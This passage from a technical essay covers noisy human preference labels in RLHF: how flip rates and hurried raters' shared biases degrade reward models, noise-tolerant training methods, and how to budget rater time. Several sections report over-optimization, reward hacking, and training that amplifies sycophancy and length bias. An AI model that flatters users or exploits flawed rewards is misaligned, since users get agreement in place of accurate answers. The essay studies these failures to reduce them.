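The formula above may explain why serious damage appears only at high flip rates. With 100,000 labels, a 10% flip rate leaves as much information as 64,000 clean labels, which is still plenty. That falls to 16,000 at a 30% flip rate, 4,000 at 40%, and 1,000 at 45%. A developer with a smaller dataset would see serious damage at a lower flip rate.

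Wrong labels may also lead to over-optimization, in which pushing harder for a high score eventually makes the responses worse. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used AI models as simulated raters and trained reward models on their labels after flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of them. They then had a language model write n responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As n grew, the win rate kept rising with clean labels, but it rose and then fell when at least 25% of the labels were flipped.

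Picking the response with the highest noisy score inevitably loses some quality, because the winning score tends to be too high. Suppose errors in the scores vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a normal distribution. The best-scoring of 16 responses (n = 16) is then 1.25 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.77 if the scores had no errors. Raising n to 1,024 would still improve the result to about 2.3, so random error of this kind can't explain a fall in quality as n grows. The reward models trained on noisy labels probably made their worst mistakes on unusual responses, which turn up more often when n is large.

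People also judged some of the AlpacaFarm models. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the noisy simulated labels beat a reference model 43% of the time, no better than its 44% before that training. The same method reached 50% with labels from a single, consistent AI rater. The noisy labels came from 13 different simulated raters, and a quarter of the labels were flipped, so the flips may not account for the whole difference.

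A reward model can remain fairly accurate at noise levels that cause problems later in training. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84.3% with no added noise, 80.4% when a quarter of the training labels were random, and 75.7% when half were. Randomizing half the labels flips roughly 25% of them, the rate at which AlpacaFarm's models began to over-optimize.

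In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and compared the others with it. More accurate reward models generally produced better language models, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for picking the best of several responses and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss much of the damage from wrong labels.

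### How haste differs from injected noise

Most of these experiments flip labels uniformly at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping the winner and loser in a fixed share of the pairs as a standard protocol. But a hurried rater's errors probably fall mostly on close pairs and long responses, for the reasons given earlier.

Gao and colleagues tested noise that falls mostly on close pairs. At the same overall error rate, it did about as much harm as flipping labels uniformly at random. That is mildly reassuring, but the errors still weren't biased in any direction. The same large model supplied the correct labels and judged the results, so the experiment couldn't reveal faults in that model's preferences.

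Noise is harder to correct when it varies between items. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *CleanRM* using single responses labeled good or bad, some of which were much more likely than others to get the wrong label. On HelpSteer, one of their three datasets, ordinary training produced a reward model that predicted the correct labels worse than a constant guess (an R² of −0.19). Correcting for a single average noise rate raised R² to 0.10, while estimating a separate rate for each response raised it to 0.34. On the other two datasets, the single rate achieved only 40% and 25% of the improvement that separate rates did.

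### Errors that lean one way

Suppose that, across many prompts, raters with enough time would choose the longer of two responses half the time, and that rushed raters supply 20% of the labels. If the rushed raters choose at random, the longer response still wins 50% of comparisons, but if they always choose the longer one, it wins 60%.

The flip rate is 10% in both cases, because a rushed rater who always picks the longer response is right half the time. But more labels help only when rushed raters choose at random. With 100 labels, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the developer might attribute it to chance. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about 1 point, and the reward model learns to predict with confidence that people prefer longer responses. More labels would also fail to average out the shared distress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize.

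Rushed raters' preference for longer responses can also change which response wins. If 20% of labels are rushed and all of those favor the longer response, it can win even when 60% of careful raters prefer the shorter one, because it gets 40% of the careful labels and all of the rushed ones, or 52% overall. The shorter response wins only if more than 62.5% of careful raters prefer it.

Training then makes the lean larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the usual form of RLHF, which raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each response as follows:

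new probability ∝ old probability × e^(strength × score)

The strength is how hard the developer pushes for a high score. In the example above, a 60–40 split of labels gives longer responses a score advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the model starts out writing long and short responses equally often, and that their scores are otherwise equal. At a strength of 1, it writes long responses 60% of the time, matching the labels. At a strength of 5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 10, 98%, even though one label in five was rushed and careful raters had no preference.

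Picking the highest-scoring of several responses has a similar effect. If half of all responses are long and every long response outscores every short one, the one picked from four will be long unless all four are short, which happens about 6% of the time. Real scores also depend on quality, which weakens both effects.

Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior is positively correlated, among the starting model's responses, with the exponential term in the formula. With weak training, the condition is simply that responses with the behavior score higher on average. The size of the change also depends on the starting model, since a model that almost never writes long responses has few of them to reinforce.

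One study traces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, to raters who favor agreement. In its experiments, gaps in reward between agreeing and corrective responses were common and shifted the model's behavior in every setup tested. The study did not examine haste, but a rater with no time to check a user's premise might well prefer the response that accepts it. The proposed fix is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. The same approach could work for length, but the developer has to know which bias to correct.

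AlpacaFarm's human data provide an example of amplification. Its raters preferred the longer response 62% of the time and responses with lists 69% of the time. The table shows the average length of the responses that a reward model trained on these labels picked as the best of n.

| Responses to choose from | Average length of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 278 characters |
| 4 | 479 characters |
| 16 | 565 characters |
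| 128 | 680 characters |

Reinforcement learning on the same labels raised the average response length to 683 characters after 40 steps, but it fell to 496 after 200, so longer training does not always produce longer responses. The raters may also have had good reasons for their choices, since people preferred the trained models to the starting model overall. However, Dubois and colleagues still found invented facts in the longer answers and couldn't tell whether accuracy had improved.

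Amplification could worsen over several rounds. In the experiment described earlier, judges with three minutes per question accepted more wrong answers from the model after RLHF training. If judges like these also supplied the next round of labels, the model would learn from mistakes that its own training had made more likely.

### Training methods that tolerate noise

When a developer knows the flip rate, a change to the loss can cancel the bias from random flips. Let L(A) and L(B) be the ordinary Bradley–Terry losses for labels that favor A and B. The corrected loss for a label that favors A is

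corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(A) − ε × L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

A label for B uses the same formula with A and B swapped. This is the two-sided version of Pan and colleagues' correction, with the same flip rate in both directions.

In the earlier example, A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, so L(A) is 0.31 and L(B) is 1.31. With a flip rate of 10%, the corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. If a careful rater would choose A, the recorded label is A nine times in ten and B once, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.31, the same as the loss from a clean label. The correction doesn't restore lost information, however, so the developer still needs the extra labels.

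Correcting for flipped labels also depends on using the right flip rate. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of careful raters would prefer the better response, and the developer assumes that 10% of labels flip. In fact, none flip for short responses and 20% flip for long ones. The corrected model then learns a preference of 87.5% for short pairs and 72.5% for long ones. The same difference in quality therefore produces a score gap about twice as large between short responses as between long ones.

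CleanRM handles noisy labels by estimating a noise rate for each item from a small set of trusted labels, which made up 5% of the training data in the main tests. The noise it was tested on came from a model's own predictions, though, and may be easier to learn than a real rater's errors. CleanRM so far handles only labels on single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave comparisons between responses to future work.

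Other methods do without trusted labels and use the model being trained to judge which labels are likely to be wrong. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability r for each rater, meaning the share of her labels that are correct. For each label, the model has a current probability P that the recorded winner really is better. The estimated chance that the label is correct is

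w = rP / [rP + (1 − r)(1 − P)]

RE-PO trains on a blend of each label and its reverse, weighted by w and 1 − w, where w is the estimated probability that the label is correct. Suppose the model gives the recorded winner only a 20% chance of being better. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69, so the original label gets most of the weight. If the rater's reliability is 0.6, w falls to 0.27 and the reversed label gets most of the weight. RE-PO then updates each rater's reliability to the average w of their labels.

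Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, which records who made each label. They count 227 raters in its training data, though another account gives 189. An AI judge compared the trained models' responses with a reference model's. With Llama 3 as the starting model, the win rate was 44.4% for RE-PO and 39.3% for ordinary DPO. With Mistral, the rates were 28.8% and 26.4%. RE-PO estimated most raters to be reliable and a smaller group to be less so. That group may include both careless raters and raters with unusual tastes.

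*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third possibility, that neither response is clearly better. The method measures how far training has moved the model toward the recorded winner, compared with other pairs. It treats a strong move toward the winner as evidence that the label is correct, a move away as evidence that it is flipped, and little movement as evidence of a tie. It then reinforces the label, reverses it or discourages a strong preference, in proportion to the evidence for each. Training starts with a short period of ordinary DPO because this measurement isn't very reliable in an untrained model.

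Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO in an average of 60.5% of comparisons. RE-PO averaged 49.2% in the same tests, no better than ordinary DPO. These results don't settle which method is better for human labels, because a reward model judged nearly all the comparisons. RE-PO's main advantage also comes from using each rater's identity, which at least one of the datasets doesn't record. In addition, each team tested its own method against its rivals'.

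On HH-RLHF, whose labels come from people, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO 56.5% of the time, and RE-PO 46.7%. Cho and colleagues also used MultiPref to test whether their method responds to human disagreement. The average weight on a tie was 0.081 when raters were unanimous, 0.090 when they split, and 0.100 for the pairs they most often called a tie. The weights rose in the expected order, but the differences were small.

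PLC-DPO also did well when labels were deliberately flipped. With 30% of labels flipped, it beat a model trained on clean labels 62% of the time on one set of 80 prompts, compared with 39% for RE-PO. These figures are rough because there were so few prompts, and PLC-DPO scored higher with 20% of labels flipped (71%) than with 5% (67%).

### How fatigue breaks their assumptions

RE-PO gives each rater a single reliability for the whole project. Suppose a rater is right 95% of the time in the morning and 75% late in the afternoon, and does equal amounts of work in each. RE-PO would at best estimate 85%. Consider again a label to which the model gives a 20% chance of being right:

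| Reliability used | Estimated chance that the label is correct |
|---|---|
| 95% (true for the morning) | 83% |
| 85% (the average) | 59% |
| 75% (true for the afternoon) | 43% |

Using the average, RE-PO gives too little weight to the morning label and treats the afternoon label as probably right when it is probably wrong. RE-PO does update its reliability estimate gradually during training, but it does so in the order the labels come up in training. Developers usually shuffle their data, so this order has nothing to do with when the rater made the labels.

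A developer with time-stamped labels could estimate a rater's reliability for each hour of a shift. None of these papers does this, and it would require far more labels per rater. A MultiPref rater judged about 225 pairs, or 28 an hour if spread over eight hours. Even if the developer knew which labels were correct, 28 labels would be enough to estimate a reliability of 85% only to within about 13 points either way.

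Fatigue and haste probably also concentrate errors on particular pairs, where the errors are harder to detect. Cho and colleagues measured how often PLC-DPO gave a flipped pair more weight as a flip than an untouched one. Chance would give 50%. At a 20% flip rate, the figure was 73% when they flipped labels at random and 49% when they flipped labels on hard pairs. At a 5% flip rate on hard pairs, it was only 29%, so the method usually gave the untouched pair more weight as a flip. If pairs that are hard for the model are also hard for a hurried rater, PLC-DPO will miss many of the errors that haste causes.

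A bias that rushed raters share is the most serious problem, because the model learns it and then applies it when estimating which labels are correct. Suppose the model has learned to reward length and gives a long response a 70% chance of being better, when a careful rater would choose the short one. If every rater's reliability is 85%, RE-PO calculates a 93% chance that a rushed label for the long response is correct, and a 71% chance that a careful label for the short one is. Over many such pairs, the careful rater's estimated reliability falls and the rushed raters' rises. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in PLC-DPO, whose evidence may be unreliable when the trained model and its starting point share systematic errors.

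Trusted labels can break this cycle if the people who make them have enough time. Pan and colleagues suggest getting them through expert audits or by having several raters label the same item. Repeated labeling works well against random label flips, but not against a bias that the raters share.

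## How to spend a fixed budget of rater time

A developer who can pay for 100 hours of rating could buy a few hundred careful labels or several thousand hasty ones. Spending more time on each label lowers the flip rate but leaves time for fewer pairs. The drift-diffusion model gives a rough way to weigh the accuracy of labels against their number.

### Quick labels or careful ones

As the previous section showed, a flip rate of ε multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)². A label that is right with probability p is therefore worth (2p − 1)² of a perfect label, and its value for each minute of rater time is

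value per minute = (2p − 1)² / (reading time + deciding time)

If one unit of time in the decision model is a minute, a careful rater judging the fairly close pair decides in 3.05 minutes and is right 88% of the time, while a quick rater decides in 0.92 minutes and is right 73% of the time. The careful label is worth 0.58 of a perfect one, and the quick label 0.21. If reading took no time, quick labels would provide more value per minute.

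| Reading time per pair | Value per minute, careful | Value per minute, quick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 minutes | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 minutes | 0.115 | 0.073 |
| 4.2 minutes (two 500-word responses) | 0.080 | 0.042 |
| 10 minutes | 0.044 | 0.020 |

The two boundaries break even at about 0.3 minutes of reading, or roughly 75 words, and almost any comparison of chatbot responses is longer than that. A rater who reads for four minutes and then decides in less than one wastes most of the reading time. Longer texts justify more careful decisions. With ten minutes of reading, raising the boundary from 2 to 3 increases the value per minute from 0.044 to 0.053, even though the decision then takes 5.43 minutes, because accuracy reaches 95%.

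The break-even point depends on the model's unit of time, which is arbitrarily set to one minute. If the unit were five minutes, the break-even point would be about a minute and a half of reading. The table's values also apply only if quick raters read everything. If the careful rater reads for two minutes and the quick one for only one, their values are nearly equal (0.115 and 0.111), but only if skipping half the text doesn't make the quick rater less accurate.

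Above all, the calculation assumes that errors are random and independent. In the earlier example, where the worse response had an advantage because it was longer, hurried raters chose it 54% of the time, so quick labels are the worse choice even when there is nothing to read.

### A second opinion or a new pair

A developer could try to repair quick labels by collecting three for each pair and taking the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

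p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each quick label is correct 73% of the time, a majority vote of three is correct 82% of the time, still below the 88% from one careful label. The three quick labels also take more time, because each rater has to read the pair. If reading takes two minutes, three quick labels take 8.8 minutes in total and one careful label takes 5.0. Five quick labels would reach about 88% but take 14.6 minutes. If the raters share a bias that makes each of them wrong 54% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 56% of the time.

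Three labels on three different pairs are usually worth more for training than three on the same pair. By the (2p − 1)² measure, the majority vote of three labels on one pair is worth at most three-quarters as much as three labels of the same quality on different pairs. Part of the loss comes from treating a 2–1 vote the same as a 3–0 vote, so a developer who collects repeat labels should keep every vote.

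In an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Where enough raters had judged the same pair of summaries, taking the most common answer of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per pair to maximize throughput.

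The arithmetic supports the decision to label new pairs rather than label the same pair three times. If agreement with the researchers is a fair measure of accuracy, a single label is worth 0.19 and a majority of three is worth 0.29, so three single labels are worth about twice as much as one majority. But the researchers also made mistakes, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If raters were right 82% of the time and researchers 84%, a single rater would agree with a researcher about 72% of the time, and a majority of three raters would do so 78% of the time. On those assumptions, three single labels are worth 1.23 and one majority is worth 0.69, which still favors new pairs.

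Other features of the project may have made it safer to rely on single labels. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour, however many comparisons they completed, although new raters had to meet minimum standards for speed and agreement. Before seeing the original post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This took extra time but exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

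Their attempts to filter the data generally hurt the reward model. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and dropping the raters with poorer agreement didn't help. The value formula suggests why. On the hardest comparisons, the least proficient raters agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time. A label that is right 65% of the time is worth 0.09, which is small but positive, and the developer has already paid for it. This result doesn't show that filtering is always a mistake, because a label that is more likely to be wrong than right has negative value.

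Each rater still got 10–20% of their comparisons from a shared pool, which let the team measure agreement and show raters where they differed. To detect shifts in raters' standards, the team also included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches. The rate at which raters preferred one source over the other stayed roughly constant.

Repeat ratings of the same item matter more when the labels are for testing models than for training them. Even for testing, though, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated budgets using real labels for emotions in conversations. Spreading labels evenly across items beat concentrating them in all 15 tests, and the difference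 was significant in 14. In one dataset, the first extra vote on an item reduced the error in predicting other votes by 0.583 (in units of log probability), and the next by only 0.221.

Several simulations seem to support using many raters per item, even if that means labelling fewer items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to real labels for toxicity, chatbot safety and similar judgements. They used it to simulate one model that answered like the raters and another with added noise, then estimated how reliably a test could tell them apart. The smallest budget that was enough to do so, often 1,000 labels or fewer, almost always involved more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found cases where as many as 100 ratings per item was best.

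The disagreement over whether to add items or raters is mostly about what the test measures. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), by two of the researchers behind the simulator, recommends more items to match the majority vote and more raters per item to capture the range of opinion. A developer who wants to know which of two chatbots wins more often should therefore collect more prompts, while one who wants to know whether a response divides people needs many raters on the same pair.

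A person who skims probably does so on item after item, so her labels are less independent than labels from different people would be. In the simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's behavior across items raised the budget needed for a significant result. For one measure on the chatbot safety data, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

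### Which pairs to label

Labels on close pairs give a reward model more information than labels on lopsided ones. If a share p of careful raters would choose response A, the information one label gives about the score gap is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for an evenly split pair, 0.106 when 88% would choose A, and 0.020 when 98% would. Close pairs take longer to judge, but they still give more information per minute. With a decision boundary of 2 and two minutes of reading per pair, the rate is 0.042 for the even split, 0.021 for the 88% pair and 0.005 for the 98% pair. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) likewise argues for asking people about near-ties, and proposes a simple algorithm for finding them.

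Simulations suggest that choosing pairs carefully could greatly reduce the number of comparisons raters need to make. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) assigned true scores to 100 imaginary items and simulated noisy choices between them. Their best method starts with random pairs, updates the scores after each round, and then pairs items whose comparison seems hardest to predict. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

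Preference data offers less room for such savings. In the simulation, any item could be compared with any other, but raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, and four responses make only six pairs. The simulated raters also never tired or took shortcuts. A slight bias toward longer responses is most likely to decide the label when two responses are nearly tied, so selecting near-ties gives that bias more influence over the reward model.

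An experiment with real labels suggests using a mixture of easy and hard pairs. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons from the OpenAI summarization data: one with the highest agreement between raters, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range of agreement, and one chosen at random. The reward model trained on the balanced set was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. The scores from that worst model had almost no correlation with experts' judgements of relevance (0.09, against 0.74 for the balanced set).

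This is consistent with the formula, which measures how well a label helps estimate one score gap. A reward model also has to learn what good writing looks like, and only 2,000 nearly random labels help little with that. Gooding and Mansoor sorted pairs by agreement after people had labeled them, but a developer has to guess beforehand which pairs raters will disagree on.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that choosing pairs with an algorithm brought almost no gain over random selection when training models of up to 7 billion parameters. AI judges supplied all the labels. The algorithm first picked prompts on which the model was uncertain, then picked the pairs with the largest predicted gap, so the experiment provides little evidence about near-ties. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection, but this was computer time, which would take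 up rater time only if people had to wait for their next pair.

Raters can also judge either more prompts or more responses to each prompt. Wen and colleagues compared these options for the data used to check reward models, with simulated raters and a fixed number of comparisons. More responses per prompt better predicted how well a reward model would do at picking the best of several responses, though the benefit faded quickly on small budgets. There was no significant advantage for reinforcement learning. The study counted comparisons but not reading time, so it may understate the benefit of more responses per prompt when prompts are long.

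### Ratings alongside comparisons

A rater could also score one response at a time instead of reading two to compare them. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, simulated a search for the best few of 10 to 160 items, using thumbs-up ratings that were right 75% of the time and comparisons that were right 85% of the time. Their method mostly rated items first, then compared the leading candidates. Using comparisons alone worked about as well when a comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings. When it used as much as three, the shortfall in the quality of the chosen items grew by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with their method.

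For chatbot responses, a comparison probably takes less than twice as long as a rating. If the prompt takes half a minute to read and each response takes two minutes, reading takes 2.5 minutes for a rating and 4.5 for a comparison, or 1.8 times as long. A comparison would have to be much harder to decide to take as long as three ratings. Separate rating tasks therefore look like a poor use of rater time in most projects.

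*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from combining ratings and comparisons, but in simulations whose conditions favored combining them. Each comparison used as much of the budget as eight ratings, and getting the best items right mattered most. In one test, a measure of accuracy rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to over 0.9 with both, as long as each method got at least a tenth of the budget. Combining them brought no benefit when a comparison and a rating used the same amount of the budget and every item mattered equally.

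Fageot and colleagues also point out that most of the work of judging a long text is analyzing it. Once a rater has read two responses and chosen one, scoring each takes only a few more seconds.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

Another way to stretch the budget is to have an AI system label most pairs and reserve people for the ones it is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) proposes a method in which a language model first labels every pair. A reward model trained on those labels then helps identify groups of pairs that are probably mislabeled, and people correct them over several rounds. The paper reports that this method matches the quality of fully human labels while avoiding most of the human work.

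A hypothetical example shows what rater time contributes. An AI system labels 1,000 pairs, 850 of them correctly, and flags 200 for human raters. The flagged pairs include 120 of its 150 mistakes. The last column shows how many of the 1,000 labels end up correct.

| Who labels the 200 flagged pairs | Accuracy on those pairs | Correct labels overall |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 40% | 850 |
| Careful raters | 88% | 946 |
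| Quick raters | 73% | 916 |
| Raters who find the flagged pairs very hard | 60% | 890 |

At five minutes a pair, the careful raters need about 17 hours, whereas labelling all 1,000 pairs would take 83. A time limit based on ordinary pairs would be too short for the flagged ones. The raters have no easy pairs to save time on, and a full day of difficult judgements may be more tiring. It also seems wise to hide the AI's answer until the rater has chosen, since people short of time tend to over-rely on AI advice.

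The number of pairs to send to people depends on how often the AI is wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025), which covers data labeling in general, recommends measuring the AI's error rate, setting the human budget to match, and adding a margin for mistakes the AI doesn't flag. In its experiments, a 10% margin nearly closed the gap in the trained models' performance on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

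Raters can also influence labels made by AI systems. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI systems labeled preference pairs using almost the same guidelines as the human raters, along with up to eight examples that included trusted labels. One careless trusted label could therefore affect many AI labels, so the trusted set is a good place to spend extra rater time.

### A plan for 100 rater-hours

The plan below assumes five raters who are paid hourly and read 240 words a minute. It sets aside ten hours for training, breaks and discussing disagreements, leaving 5,400 minutes for labeling. The times for checking and deciding are guesses that a developer should replace after a short pilot.

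| | Ordinary responses | Short chat replies | Long technical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Two of 500 words | 240-word conversation, four replies of 60 words | 120-word question, two answers of 1,200 words |
| Set size | 2 | 4, ranked | 2 |
| Reading | 4.2 minutes | 2 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Checking and deciding | 3.8 minutes | 1.25 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Target average time | 8 minutes | 3.25 minutes | 21 minutes |
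| Upper limit | 16 minutes | 7 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Tasks in 90 hours | 675 | 1,660 | 257 |
| Second opinions | 68 | 166 | 51 |
| Hidden repeats | 34 | 83 | None |
| Different prompts | 573 | 1,411 | 206 |

The target applies to a rater's average over a shift, not to each task. The upper limit is mainly for catching abandoned tasks, and it is too low if it cuts off more than about one judgement in twenty during the pilot.

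For ordinary responses, a five-minute timer would raise the number of comparisons from 675 to 1,080. If accuracy fell from 88% to 73%, the labels would be worth about 40% less in total. The shorter timer would be better only if accuracy stayed above 80%. A pilot could test this by randomly assigning raters to the two timers and comparing their answers with trusted labels on difficult pairs.

Short replies work well in sets of four because the rater reads the conversation only once and can easily remember all four. A pair would take 1.75 minutes, so she could judge 1.9 pairs in the time it takes to rank one set. By the formula given earlier for set size, ranking is more efficient if errors within a set have an average correlation below about 0.45. Five raters would each see about 17 hidden repeats, enough for a rough check on each person. With ordinary responses, each would see only about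 seven, so the developer should pool them to estimate consistency across the project.

Long answers are better compared in pairs, because reading four would take 20 minutes and give the rater a lot to remember. Hidden repeats make less sense here, because at 5% there would be only 13 of them, and a rater may well recognize a pair she spent about 20 minutes reading and judging. The plan doubles the share of second opinions instead and has the two raters discuss any disagreement. In the summarization project, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. If raters disagree on 30% of the 51 shared pairs, ten-minute discussions between two people would use about five of the ten hours set aside.

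A set of 206 pairs of long answers is too small to train a general reward model, but it is enough to estimate how often one model beats another, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. For training, the developer could have an AI system label a larger set and give people about 150 of the pairs it labels with low confidence. The other 50 or so should be chosen at random, because raters would otherwise miss the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.
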